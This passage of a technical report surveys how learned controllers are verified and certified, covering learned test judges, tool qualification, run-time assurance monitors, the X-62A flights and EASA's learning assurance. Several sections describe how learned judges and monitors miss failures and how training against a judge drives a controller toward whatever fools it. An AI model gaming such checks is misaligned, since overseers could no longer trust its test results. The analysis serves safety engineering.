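The search for a certificate can fail even when the system is stable. The learner may search among the wrong kind of functions, and Chang and colleagues point out that some very simple stable systems have no polynomial Lyapunov function. Training may also stop at a poor solution, or the verifier may run out of time. When a proof succeeds, the true region of attraction is often larger than the certified one. Dai and colleagues' pendulum reached its target even from states outside the box they had checked.

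Program proofs have the same limitation. All 849 statements in *VeruSAGE-Bench* have proofs that Verus accepts, but no combination of model and agent that Yang, Hawblitzel and colleagues tried could prove 37 of them. If the code had been new and had no human proof, engineers could not have told from these failures whether it met its specification.

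## When an error in the learned tool creates false assurance

A failed search for a proof leaves engineers unsure whether a system is safe, but errors in some other learned tools can wrongly persuade them that it is. The table sorts five uses of learning in verification by what happens when the tool is wrong.

| What the learned tool does | Typical error | Can the error make an unsafe system look safe? | Independent check |
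|---|---|---|---|
| Proposes counterexamples | Misses a real failure | Only if engineers treat an empty search as evidence of safety | Replay each reported failure; search again with a different method |
| Proposes proofs | Proposes an invalid proof | No, if the checker is sound and a person has read the specification | A sound proof checker |
| Chooses samples for a failure rate | Leaves out a type of crash | Yes, because the estimate is too low | A fixed share of natural tests; failures found by another method |
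| Simulates the world | Fails to reproduce a real failure | Yes | Matched runs on a track, including scenarios the system passed in simulation |
| Judges whether a test was passed | Passes a failed run | Yes | People or exact measurements judge a random sample of the passes again |

A failure rate or a "pass" is harder to check than a reported collision or a proof, because checking it completely means repeating the work. For instance, when the on-policy sampler underestimated a crash rate, nothing in the sampler's output showed that anything was missing.

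### Learned test judges

Every test needs a rule for deciding whether the system passed. For two simulated aircraft, a line of code can check whether they came within the limits for a near mid-air collision. The rule is harder to write for a robot arm that has to put a can in a basket, and outside a simulator the can's exact position isn't available. Some researchers therefore show a video of the run to a vision-language model, a network that answers questions about images, and ask it whether the robot succeeded.

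Saurabh, Valle and colleagues (2026), in *VISOR*, tested two such judges on 1,032 simulated videos of robot arms, half of which showed failures. They report precision, the share of runs judged successful that really were, and recall, the share of successful runs that the judge recognised. For safety, the share of failed runs that the judge passed matters more. With equal numbers of successes and failures, it is

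recall × (1 − precision) / precision

| Task | GPT-4.1: failed runs passed | GPT-4.1: good runs rejected | Gemini 2.5 Flash: failed runs passed | Gemini 2.5 Flash: good runs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move an object near another | 5% | 75% | 57% | 27% |
| Pick up an object | 16% | 46% | 54% | 16% |
| Put an object in another | 2% | 26% | 18% | 35% |
| Put an object on another | 3% | 25% | 42% | 13% |

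In one error, a robot put a Coca-Cola can in the basket instead of a Pepsi can, and the judge passed the run. Gemini assigned its verdicts an average probability above 99.9% on every task, so rechecking only the uncertain verdicts would have been a poor way to find its mistakes. Four open models did even worse in a small trial, where they passed every run.

*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) covers more varied material, with 2,197 attempts from 14 sources, most of them real robots. It scored 13 judges by balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of successes and failures that a judge classifies correctly, on which guessing scores 0.5. The best judge, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 0.77, and none exceeded 0.60 on assembly tasks that depend on whether two parts touched. When the video was ambiguous, the judges tended to output "success", which is the more dangerous way to err.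 Models trained to detect robot failures did worse than nearly all the general-purpose ones.

Newer models are probably better. In *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3.8-27B wrongly passed about 10% of failures in two simple simulated tasks, while the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B passed about 21%.

*AutoMT* (2025) uses language models to automate tests of self-driving cars that change a scene, for example by adding snow, and check that the car responds as it should. Human reviewers agreed with the automatic verdict in 66% of cases. In 19% of all cases, the tool reported no violation but the reviewers saw one. These missed violations made up 39% of all the violations the reviewers saw.

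Language models judge answers much better when a person has already written down the right one. In *Evaluating Video LLMs' Understanding of Corner Cases in Autonomous Driving* (2026), a language model compared other models' descriptions of unusual driving scenes with human descriptions. Its verdicts on 100 answers matched people's with a kappa of 0.96, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. The researchers chose this judge because it scored best on those same answers, so the figure is probably slightly too high. The method also requires people to describe every scene.

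Another approach is to have a language model write the pass rule once, as code that reads positions from the simulator. *MANGO* (Valle, Ali and colleagues, 2026) breaks an instruction such as "store the bottle in the fridge" into opening the door, picking up the bottle, placing it and closing the door, with a rule for each step. The generated rules caught about as many failures as hand-written ones and also showed which step had gone wrong. An engineer can read such a rule before using it, which nobody can do with a judge's verdict on a video. But an error in the rule affects every test that uses it.

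### Hazard analyses and safety cases

Language models can also help before there is anything to test. A hazard analysis lists the ways a system could cause harm, and engineers derive safety requirements from it. In System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), they ask how each command in the system could be dangerous, for example if it is missing, wrong or late. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025) uses language models for parts of this work and reports high accuracy in tests on real analyses.

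A model used for hazard analysis can waste reviewers' time by inventing hazards, and it can create false assurance by omitting them. For example, the analysis of a collision avoidance system might omit traffic below the altitude at which the system stops giving instructions. Nobody would then write a requirement for that traffic or test the system against it, and the system could still pass every later check. Comparing the model's list with a human analyst's reveals an omission only if the analyst thought of the hazard.

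*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) instructs its model to give its confidence and evidence for each item, to mark every standard it cites as needing verification, and never to present the analysis as ready for certification. If the model follows these instructions, reviewers can more easily catch anything it made up, but the instructions don't help them find hazards it missed, because a missing hazard has no entry to mark.

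A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. In *LLMs as Judges*, Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) had four language models review safety cases and similar documents. The models found some real weaknesses, but they also made things up and gave comments too generic to be useful, so the researchers concluded that human reviewers are still necessary. The researchers scored the reviews for coherence, usefulness and informativeness, but a regulator can't tell from those scores what share of the flaws a model missed.

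Andreasyan, Struve and colleagues (2026), in *RISC-V Functional Safety for Autonomous Automotive Systems*, consider the risk of invented content unacceptable when a language model drafts certification documents by itself. They propose basing each draft on a database that links requirements, tests and clauses of the standards, but have not tested the idea. Such a database could show that a requirement lacks evidence, but it could not reveal a hazard that nobody had entered.

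### How standards grade a tool

Tool qualification means showing that engineers can trust a development or verification tool's output for their intended use. In aviation, DO-330, a companion to DO-178C, provides the guidance. According to the Forum for Aeronautical Software's *Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020), a tool needs qualification if nobody verifies its output and it replaces, reduces or automates a step that DO-178C requires. Compilers usually don't need qualification, because tests of the finished program check their output.

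The tool qualification level (TQL) depends on how critical the airborne software is and what the tool's errors could do. Rapita Systems, which sells testing tools, and Pothon (2013), in *DO-330/ED-215 Benefits of the New Tool Qualification Document*, describe the scheme as follows:

| What the tool could do | Level A software | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert an error into the airborne software | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
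| Miss an error, when engineers also use its result to drop or reduce other checks | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Miss an error, with the other checks still in place | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

TQL-1 has 76 objectives and TQL-5 has 14. If a tool proves that a program never divides by zero and engineers claim only that result, TQL-5 is enough. If they also use the proof to justify skipping some tests of Level A software, the tool needs TQL-4, because DO-178C relies on several checks to catch each error and they have removed one.

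A learned test judge would normally fall in the last row of the table, since it can miss an error but can't insert one. TQL-5 requires no evidence of how a tool's developers built it, which is reasonable when other checks would probably catch what the tool misses. But most of the safety evidence for a learned component comes from running tests, so there are fewer other checks to catch a failed run that the judge passes. TQL-5 also requires the user to state what the tool must do and test that it does. For a learned judge, that means collecting runs that people have already judged.

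ISO 26262, the safety standard for cars, grades tools on tool impact and tool error detection. Tool impact is TI1 if no error in the tool could introduce or hide a safety fault, and TI2 otherwise. Analog Devices' *ISO 26262 Essentials* explains that tool error detection is TD1 if engineers have high confidence that they would prevent or detect an error, TD2 if their confidence is medium, and TD3 in all other cases. A tool needs qualification only if it is rated TI2 and either TD2 or TD3.

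Adding checks can therefore replace qualification. In *ISO 26262*, Slotosch, Wildmoser and colleagues analysed 37 tools that a company used to develop car software. Eleven would have needed qualification, but after the company added mostly simple checks, such as inspecting a log file, only one did. Most of these researchers worked for a firm that makes software for such analyses. They note that DO-178C doesn't lower a tool's level even if a later step would probably catch its errors.

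Spot checks of a learned judge would hardly justify TD1. Suppose the judge passes 10,000 runs, 200 of them wrongly, and a person reviews a random 5% of the passes. The reviewer will see about ten of the errors, enough to show that the judge is unreliable, but the other 190 will remain in the record as passes. If the judge wrongly passes only two runs, the same review has about a 90% chance of missing both.

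Qualification also applies to only one version of a tool. *Foundation Models for Software Engineering of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) points out that each new version needs qualifying again, which is slow and expensive, and that language model developers release new versions quickly.

In a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities, the European Union's aviation safety agency, EASA (2026), wrote that AI-based tools "whose outputs are fully and independently verified may not require qualification". It said that people who rely on a tool's output in safety-related work without such verification should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. The paper contributes to international discussion and does not create a rule.

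On this view, a learned tool that proposes proofs may need no qualification if a separate program checks every proof. Engineers would have to qualify the checker instead, because they rely on it. Fully verifying the output of a learned test judge would mean having someone judge every run again, which removes most of the reason for using the judge. Learned judges and simulators will usually need qualification if their results count as safety evidence.

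### Shared blind spots

Engineers often respond to an unreliable check by adding another. If each of two checks misses a share p of faults, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is

p² + ρp(1 − p)

If two checks each miss a fault with probability p = 10%, the probability that both miss it is 1% if the misses are independent (correlation ρ = 0), 3.7% if ρ = 0.3, and 10% if both checks always miss the same faults (ρ = 1).

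The checks' misses can be correlated even if neither check influences the other. Suppose a system has 1,000 faults, and 100 of them involve situations that are rare in the data from which both checks learned. Each check misses 82 of those 100 faults and 18 of the other 900, or 10% overall. Even if their misses are independent within each group, the checks share about 67 misses among those 100 faults and hardly any among the other 900. Together they miss about 6.8% of all faults, nearly seven times the 1% obtained by multiplying their overall miss rates.

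A tester and the system it tests can share a blind spot when they learned from similar data or are the same kind of model. Suppose a pedestrian detector, a traffic simulator and a test judge all learned from recordings with almost no skateboarders. The detector may miss a skateboarder, but the simulator will seldom generate one, and when it does, the judge may not recognise the danger. In robotics, Saurabh and colleagues explain that many new controllers are extended vision-language models, the same kind of model as the judge that evaluates them.

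Saurabh and colleagues suggest combining their two judges, for instance by a vote. If a run had to satisfy both judges and their errors were independent, the pair would pass about 8% of the failed pick-up runs. If Gemini also passes every failed run that GPT-4.1 passes, the figure would stay at 16%, and the second judge would only reject more good runs.

Asking the same judge repeatedly helps even less. *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (2026) added random errors to a detector that tells a robot when a step is complete. An error rate of 10% did no harm, but at higher rates false reports of success hurt performance badly, because the robot moved on to the next step too early. The added errors were independent from one moment to the next, but according to the paper, a real detector may repeat the same mistake for a long time.

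Checks that use different information are more likely to have different blind spots. For example, a bad camera angle doesn't affect a rule that reads an object's position from the simulator. To show with 95% confidence that two checks together miss less than 1% of faults, engineers need about 300 known faults that are representative of real ones, and at least one of the checks must catch each fault.

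### Training until the tester is satisfied

Suppose a learned tester passes 10% of unsafe controllers, and developers revise their controller each time it fails. If the revisions make it no safer, and the verdicts on different versions are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 versions passes is

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%

The developers may be honest, but they have kept revising the controller until the tester wrongly accepted it. Using the tester's verdict as a training reward is even riskier, because training then moves the controller towards whatever the tester accepts, safe or not. Guan and colleagues cite an earlier robot study, *CriticHack*, in which optimising against a visual reward raised the success rate but also led to more failures involving the wrong object.

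Their own experiment shows that a judge's miss rate can rise even if nobody trains against it. A simulated robot had to place a cube in a tray, and it learned only from attempts the simulator confirmed as successes. A vision-language model judged the attempts using footage from a low camera but played no part in the training. One common failure was a "hover", in which the robot never let go of the cube.

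| | Before training | During training |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that succeeded | 66.8% | 97.0% |
| Attempts that ended in a hover | 15.9% | 1.8% |
| Hovers that the judge passed | 31.1% | 50.0% |
| Attempts that were hovers and that the judge passed | 5.0% | 0.9% |

The robot became much better, and fewer failures went unnoticed in total. But more of the remaining hovers were so low that the tray's rim hid the gap under the cube. In a separate test, the judge passed 148 of 160 hovers below the rim and none of 160 above it. An earlier set of test images had included only hovers above the rim from this angle, so the judge had appeared to have no weakness there.

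About half of the rise in the judge's miss rate also appeared when the researchers refitted the controller to all its attempts, good and bad. That part came from the fitting method, not from learning to succeed, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other robots. Still, engineers who corrected the later count of hovers using the judge's miss rate from before training would estimate a hover rate of 1.3% instead of 1.8%.

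Developers can reduce both problems by keeping a different tester out of the training loop and using it only once, on the finished system, as they would a final test set. They also need to remeasure the judge's miss rate on failures of the current version.

### Why imperfect tools can still be worth using

Human judgement is also an imperfect standard. In *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), pairs of people judged whether 160 recorded runs of software agents were safe, and the people in each pair agreed with each other only 80% of the time. GPT-5.4's verdicts matched those of individual reviewers 78% of the time. Reviewers of the driving tests in *AutoMT* agreed only slightly more often than chance would predict, with a kappa of 0.25. In *DailySafe* (2026), the verdicts of a newer judge, Claude Opus 5.5, matched human safety verdicts in 269 of 300 everyday interactions.

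Yu and colleagues mention that the safety case for an air traffic control system can exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents. Reviewers faced with that much material may comment on the presentation rather than the argument.

Hand-written tests also pass runs they should fail. Valle and colleagues describe robots that dropped an object next to a cabinet and then pushed it inside by closing the door. The test checked only that the object was in the cabinet and the door was shut, so it counted these runs as successes.

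Pothon explains that DO-330 is intended to encourage tools that are at least as dependable as the manual work they replace. By that standard, a tool doesn't have to be perfect, but someone has to measure how well people do the same job.

A fair comparison must also account for how many runs people can review. Suppose 10,000 robot runs contain 50 failures. Someone who has time to watch 200 runs would see one failure on average. A judge with GPT-4.1's error rates on the "put on" task would flag about 48 of the 50 failures, along with about 2,500 good runs. It would take about seven seconds and cost about three cents per run. People could then watch the flagged runs and discard the false alarms. They would miss about two failures, and their estimate of the failure rate would be about 3% too low. This assumes that the judge misses no larger a share of these failures than of those used to measure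 its accuracy.

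## Limiting a learned controller while it runs

Testing will miss some failures, so engineers also try to build systems that survive them. In run-time assurance, an unverified learned controller drives or flies the vehicle while a monitor repeatedly predicts whether a safe recovery is still possible. If recovery is about to become impossible, a simpler, verified backup takes over. The learned controller can make mistakes without causing an accident, provided the monitor and backup work.

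### A simple backup for a complex controller

In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues trace the idea to the Simplex architecture, which Seto and others named in 1998. Lui Sha applied it to aerospace in 2001, with a high-assurance controller protecting a high-performance one. He described this as using "simplicity to control complexity".

*A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) writes the rule as a formula. If the learned controller asks for command u, the machine carries out

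u, if the predicted next state is in the safe set

u_b, the backup's command, otherwise

The safe set contains only states from which the backup can keep the system safe. A car five metres from a wall and heading straight for it at motorway speed hasn't crashed yet, but it is outside the safe set because no brakes could stop it in time.

The standards body ASTM made this design a standard, F3269, in 2017. The first edition covered only unmanned aircraft. According to ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), the second edition may also suit parts of crewed aircraft and ground systems. It presents run-time assurance as an alternative to verifying the complex function itself.

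The standard requires a monitor that can detect misbehaviour and a recovery function that can keep the aircraft safe at every operating point of the learned controller. Nagarajan and colleagues explain that designers must fill any gap with a new monitor or recovery function, or forbid operation there. The safeguards also need the assurance level that the learned function would otherwise have needed. If that function's failure could be catastrophic, the monitor, the switch and the backup must all meet the strictest requirements.

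In one example from the standard, a learned autopilot has two backups. A conventional recovery function takes over first, and the pilot can disengage the autopilot as a last resort. In another, a cargo drone that leaves its permitted area ends its flight before it can reach a populated area.

This arrangement makes retraining much easier, because the evidence about the monitor and the backup remains valid if it never depended on the network. One aim of the 2021 edition is to let developers upgrade the complex function with few changes to an existing approval.

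### A correct monitor with a wrong distance

Suppose a learned controller drives a car at 20 m/s towards a stationary obstacle. The backup brakes at 5 m/s², and the brakes take 0.5 seconds to respond. The car needs

20 × 0.5 + 20² / (2 × 5) = 10 + 40 = 50 metres

to stop. The monitor lets the learned controller drive while the obstacle is more than 50 metres away and then hands over to the backup.

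Now suppose the distance comes from a perception system that overstates it by 20%. When the system reports 50 metres, the obstacle is really about 42 metres away. The car covers 10 metres before the brakes respond and hits the obstacle at

√(20² − 2 × 5 × 31.7) ≈ 9 m/s

or about 33 km/h. The monitor's logic was correct, and the backup braked exactly as promised. The guarantee failed because it assumed an accurate distance. A wet road could defeat it too. If the car can brake at only 3 m/s², it needs 77 metres.

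Collins Aerospace's slide presentation *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) argues that a learned component may still behave unexpectedly, but that the architecture prevents this from affecting safety. The argument is reasonable for a learned controller whose monitor has its own trustworthy sensors, but it doesn't hold if the monitor depends on the learned component for information about its surroundings.

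Engineers can add a margin. If the error never exceeds 20%, handing over at a reported 60 metres is enough, although the car brakes 10 metres too early whenever the reading is accurate. But engineers still have to verify the perception system to show that the error never exceeds 20%.

F3269 addresses this with an input manager, which checks unassured data before the safeguards may use it. For instance, it could compare the camera's distance estimate with a radar's and pass on the shorter one. The monitor then receives an overstated distance only if both sensors overstate it, or if the radar misses the obstacle while the camera overstates its distance.

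### Switching and filtering

A Simplex switch gives the backup either no control or all of it. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) contrasts this with filters that correct commands gradually. Its example of a switched backup is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System on fighter jets, which takes over when the aircraft is about to hit the ground, rolls it level and pulls up.

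The usual filter looks for the safe command closest to the one the controller asked for. Imagine a car that follows speed commands perfectly and has a filter with the rule

speed ≤ distance / 4

in metres and seconds. At 40 metres from an obstacle, the limit is 10 m/s. If the controller asks for 8 m/s, the filter leaves the command alone, and if it asks for 12, the car gets 10. Following the limit down from 20 m/s never requires braking harder than 5 m/s², so the car can always obey it.

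The filter changes each command as little as its rule allows, but it intervenes earlier than a switch would. At 20 m/s, it starts slowing the car 80 metres from the obstacle, whereas a switch could start braking at 40 metres if the brakes engaged instantly. A better rule would follow the car's real braking curve more closely. Such a rule is much harder to find for an aircraft, which has many more state variables.

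Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, describe the weaknesses of both designs. Filters that optimise each command can cause chattering, rapid back-and-forth changes in control. A Simplex switch avoids that optimisation but can let the learned controller operate only where engineers have certified the backup. If their proof covers a small region, the monitor overrides the learned controller in many situations that the backup would have handled.

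Their remedy is to have several backups and work out at run time which regions are safe in the current context. They report that this kept a path-following system safe when they injected faults, and that it protected a controller trained to imitate examples.

### The X-62A flights

The X-62A VISTA is a modified F-16 that the US Air Force uses to test flight software. In December 2022, learned controllers flew it on 12 test flights against simulated opponents. Edwards Air Force Base's *DoD artificial intelligence agents successfully pilot fighter jet* quotes an official who credited the aircraft's "safety trip system" with letting one team fly an agent, update it and fly it again within hours.

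In September 2023, learned controllers flew the X-62A in mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. The two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour, according to *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024). Safety pilots on board could disengage the learned controller independently, but never had to during the dogfights.

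The programme made 21 flights from December 2022 to September 2023, and Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024) reports that the pilots never had to take over. Even if this applies to all 21, it is weak statistical evidence, because 21 independent flights without a takeover are consistent with a takeover rate as high as 13% per flight, at 95% confidence. The team also changed over 100,000 lines of flight-critical software during the programme, so the flights did not all test the same system.

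The official accounts contain little else about safety. DARPA, the military research agency that ran the programme, claims in a video that the aircraft never violated human norms for safe flight, according to Breaking Defense's *In a ‘world first,’ DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet* (2024). Officials would not release the number of wins and losses, citing national security. The announcements also omit how often the automatic safeguards intervened, so it is unclear whether the learned controllers flew safely by themselves or the safeguards kept correcting them.

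There is far more detail about a later safeguard on the same aircraft, but a human pilot was flying. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe a filter called Guardrails, which they tested on five flights in September 2024. Its backup is a level 180-degree turn. The on-board computer simulates this turn from the aircraft's current state and records h, the smallest margin to any limit along the way. The filter then blends the two commands:

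command = (1 − λ) × pilot + λ × backup, where λ = e^(−βh)

At h = 0, λ is 1 and the backup has full control. With β = 1, the backup's share is 37% at h = 1 and 5% at h = 3. Blending the two commands this way needs less computation than searching for the closest safe command, which matters for a model with eight state variables.

The pilots deliberately tried to break through an altitude floor, an altitude ceiling and the edge of a permitted area. Guardrails kept the aircraft inside these limits in all 14 test scenarios. Guardrails also had to keep the load between 0.2 and 4 g, but the measured load exceeded these limits by fractions of a g. The filter had limited the commanded load correctly, but the aircraft's response was more complicated than Singletary and colleagues' simple model. The aircraft also bounced gently when a pilot kept pushing against an altitude limit, and the filter started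 to intervene relatively far from the floor.

A pilot who deliberately tries to exceed the limits is a good test, because the mathematical guarantee does not depend on who gives the commands. But a learned controller might change its commands faster than any pilot, so the result may not fully apply to one. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) put a related filter around a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, but only in a simulation of the X-62A.

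Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports that a learned controller made 27 intercepts of a real jet over eight flights, using live data from an infrared sensor instead of simulated target data. The announcement doesn't describe the safeguards. In a parallel programme in April 2026, the Air Force tested "enhanced safety rules" meant to keep autonomous aircraft within limits set by their users, according to EIN Presswire's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*. It gives no results for these rules.

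### Correcting a network from a table

For the collision avoidance networks, engineers know the correct advisory at every point of the table, so they can correct errors rather than only predict them. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* adds a list of corrections to the network. The researchers train the network, run it on every grid point, and store the correct advisory for each point where the network's advisory differs from the table's. In flight, the computer rounds the situation to the nearest grid point and uses the stored advisory if that point is on the list. Otherwise, it uses the network's advisory.

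The combined system therefore matches the table at every grid point, however bad the network is, though a worse network makes the list longer. The researchers built one system for turns and another for climbs and descents, both based on simplified open-source versions of ACAS X. Sizes are in MiB (about a million bytes each).

| System | Grid points the network gets right | Networks | Corrections | Total | Plain list of all advisories |
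|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal | 99.65% | 3.22 | 1.54 | 4.76 | 2.1 |
| Vertical | 97.77% | 1.44 | 221.40 | 222.83 | 34.8 |

Both systems fit on current avionics computers and take less than 0.1 milliseconds per advisory on a workstation, while ACAS X needs only one advisory a second. The paper compares their sizes with the four gigabytes that it says a full ACAS X table would need, but the simplified versions have much smaller tables. The last column, calculated from the paper's grid sizes, shows the size of a plain list that stores one byte for every grid point. This list would give exactly the same advisories in less than half the space, without any network.

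The corrections take up so much space because each one occupies 210 to 280 bytes. The researchers estimate that a more compact format would shrink the vertical system to about 20 MiB, slightly smaller than the plain list. The case for the method may be stronger for the full ACAS Xu, which they estimate has about 1.2 billion states for each part of the table, but they have not built a system of that size.

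The guarantee also doesn't cover the quality of the advisories between grid points. The original tables interpolate between neighbouring scores, but this system uses the nearest grid point. An earlier version of the method, from 2021, instead used a neural network verifier to check whole boxes of the input space, but only for one time to closest approach and one pair of speeds.

Safety nets work when the inputs form a finite grid small enough to check completely and every point has a trusted answer. They suit compressed tables and perhaps other small controllers with a complete reference, but not pedestrian detectors. Even the 8-by-16 grey images in the taxiing study have about 10³⁰⁸ possible values at 256 shades per pixel, too many to check.

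### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

For controllers that use cameras, engineers often add a second learned component that flags images unlike the training data. One common design is a network trained to compress each image to a few numbers and then rebuild it. It rebuilds familiar images well, so a large error suggests an unfamiliar image. When the error passes a threshold, the system can brake or hand control to a backup.

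Researchers often set the threshold so that the monitor accepts 95% of familiar images, then report how many unfamiliar ones it also accepts. This makes monitors easy to compare, but each one wrongly flags the other 5% of familiar images. At 30 frames a second, that is 1.5 false alarms a second. To raise only one false alarm in 1,000 hours of driving, the monitor could wrongly flag no more than about one frame in 100 million.

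Requiring ten flagged frames in a row would reduce false alarms. The chance of ten consecutive false alarms would be about 10⁻¹³ if the errors were independent, but successive frames are nearly identical, so a false alarm on one frame will probably recur on the next. Waiting for ten frames also takes a third of a second, in which the car in the braking example travels nearly seven metres.

Establishing how many unfamiliar images the monitor misses is even harder. Engineers can test it on snow, tunnels or skateboarders, but a high detection rate on these doesn't show that the monitor will recognise something nobody anticipated. Like "pedestrian", "unfamiliar" has no precise specification, and the monitor is itself a network fitted to a finite set of images, so verifying it poses the same problem as verifying the detector.

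A monitor for unfamiliar images also does not reliably detect wrong answers. It would raise no alarm if the perception system overstated distances by 20% on ordinary sunny days, and it might reject a photograph of a pedestrian in an unusual coat whom the detector had found easily.

Such a monitor can still be worthwhile as an extra layer. If it can only make the car more cautious, and engineers keep every other margin as it was, the car is no less safe than before when the monitor misses an error. The monitor becomes dangerous when engineers treat the lack of an alarm as evidence that the perception system is right and so reduce the other margins.

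### The price of a safeguard

Every safeguard has to intervene before the danger is certain, which makes the system slower or less useful. Too many interventions can also lead people to restrict the safeguard. TCAS, the collision-avoidance system on aircraft, is in effect a run-time monitor for human pilots. Its altitude limit, which mattered in the 2025 collision over the Potomac, was such a restriction.

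In some situations, no backup action is safe. A car can usually stop, but stopping in the fast lane of a motorway may cause the collision it is meant to prevent. An airliner cannot stop in flight, and a climb that avoids one aircraft may lead towards another. Under the coverage rule in F3269, designers would have to keep the learned controller out of such situations, which may rule out much of its intended use.

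Handing control to a person may not solve this. A test pilot on the X-62A watches constantly and expects trouble, while a driver who has done nothing for an hour may need many seconds to understand what is happening. At 20 m/s, each of those seconds adds 20 metres to the stopping distance.

Switching between controllers can also cause problems. If a noisy sensor reads 49 metres, then 51, then 49 again, a monitor with a threshold of 50 metres will keep passing control back and forth. Engineers can prevent this by returning control only once the distance exceeds, say, 60 metres, but the backup then drives for longer. A false reading of zero metres could make a car brake hard in fast traffic needlessly. With several monitors, one may call for a climb while another calls for a turn, and Nagarajan and colleagues list choosing between them as a problem that needs more research.

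A safeguard also doesn't remove the need to know how often the learned controller fails. Suppose the controller needs the safeguard once in 1,000 hours, and the target is at most one accident in a billion hours. The safeguard can then fail at most once in every million times it is needed. Demonstrating this by testing alone would take about three million independent interventions without a failure, in the kinds of situation the learned controller gets into. A proof about a simple backup can replace much of that testing, but not the part that concerns the sensors. If developers make the learned controller ten times as reliable, the system can meet the same target with a safeguard that fails ten times as often when needed.

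## What certification authorities ask for

A developer has to persuade the certification authority that a learned controller and its safeguards are safe. How much evidence the authority wants depends mainly on how bad a failure could be.

### Design assurance levels

Aircraft designers list the ways each function could fail and grade the worst effect of each failure. The grade sets the design assurance level (DAL), which uses the same letters as the software levels in DO-178C. The probabilities below are the usual limits for airliners.

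| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Acceptable probability per flight hour | DO-178C objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ | 71 |
| B | Hazardous: a few deaths or serious injuries | 10⁻⁷ | 69 |
| C | Major: much more work for the crew, possibly injuries | 10⁻⁵ | 62 |
| D | Minor: slightly smaller safety margins | 10⁻³ | 26 |
| E | None | No limit | 0 |

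The probabilities apply to the whole function, including hardware that wears out, but nobody calculates a failure probability for the software. Engineers instead meet more objectives at the higher levels, and someone other than the developer must do more of the checking. The authority then assumes that software developed this carefully contains few dangerous errors.

The same task can have different levels depending on how the aircraft uses the result. *Runway Sign Classifier* describes a system that finds and reads airport signs in camera images. If the system only shows the signs to the pilots, it is Level D. If it warns the crew or applies the brakes when the aircraft is about to cross a holding position without permission, it is Level C. A version that guides an aircraft as it taxis by itself would be Level B or A, depending on the type of aircraft.

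### EASA's levels and learning assurance

EASA, the European aviation safety agency, has a second scale for the division of work between people and machines. At Level 0, the AI processes information that isn't linked to any decision. At Level 1, it assists a person. At Level 2, it makes decisions or acts automatically under human oversight, and at Level 3 there is little or no human intervention in real time. These levels don't measure danger, since a system that only gives advice can still be critical. For example, a wrong collision avoidance advisory could lead to a collision.

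For conventional systems, engineers work down from requirements to code and then test back up, a process they draw as a V. EASA wants the checks on a learned component to cover the data and the training as well, and calls this learning assurance. In a passage quoted by Aviation Today (2021), EASA said the main challenge was to guarantee that a model trained on samples would perform well enough on operational data outside those samples.

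*Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, describes the resulting life cycle as a W, made up of two Vs. In the first V, engineers specify, train and verify the model. In the second, they convert it into software or hardware for the aircraft and verify the result. The three work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, which will have to comply with the rules.

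EASA also expects explanations suited to the system's users, and recorded data for monitoring and accident investigation. It warns that a person placed "in the loop" also needs a workable role, training and a way to override the system.

At first, EASA will accept learned components only if they are below Level B and were trained offline on labelled examples. The ACAS Xu networks meet the training condition, since they were trained to imitate a table. But a network that issues collision avoidance advisories would probably be too critical to qualify. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* notes that an incorrect ACAS X advisory could be catastrophic.

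### A runway sign reader, step by step

The sign reader's developers worked mainly from DO-178C, but they also matched their work to EASA's objectives, so it illustrates most of the W.

**Requirements and operational design domain.** The requirements called for images from three US airports (San Francisco, Boston and San Diego), taken in fair weather, rain, snow and fog, at four times of day, and at distances of 10 to 16 metres from the sign. Anyone can check these conditions, unlike a definition of a sign in terms of pixels.

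**Data management.** EASA asks developers to show that the data are correct, complete and representative of the domain. The sign reader's developers tagged every image with its conditions and wrote a program that counts the images for each requirement. One of its reports covers 552 images, of which 48 show snow. Even if these 48 were all independent test images and the network read every one correctly, its error rate in snow could still be as high as 6%, at 95% confidence. The images also came from flight simulators, and the count does not measure how well they match those from a real camera.

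Developers must keep enough records to trace a finished model back to its data and training run. To claim certification credit for the training process, they must also qualify the training tools. EASA prefers that they rely as little as possible on the training environment and concentrate on the fixed model that will fly.

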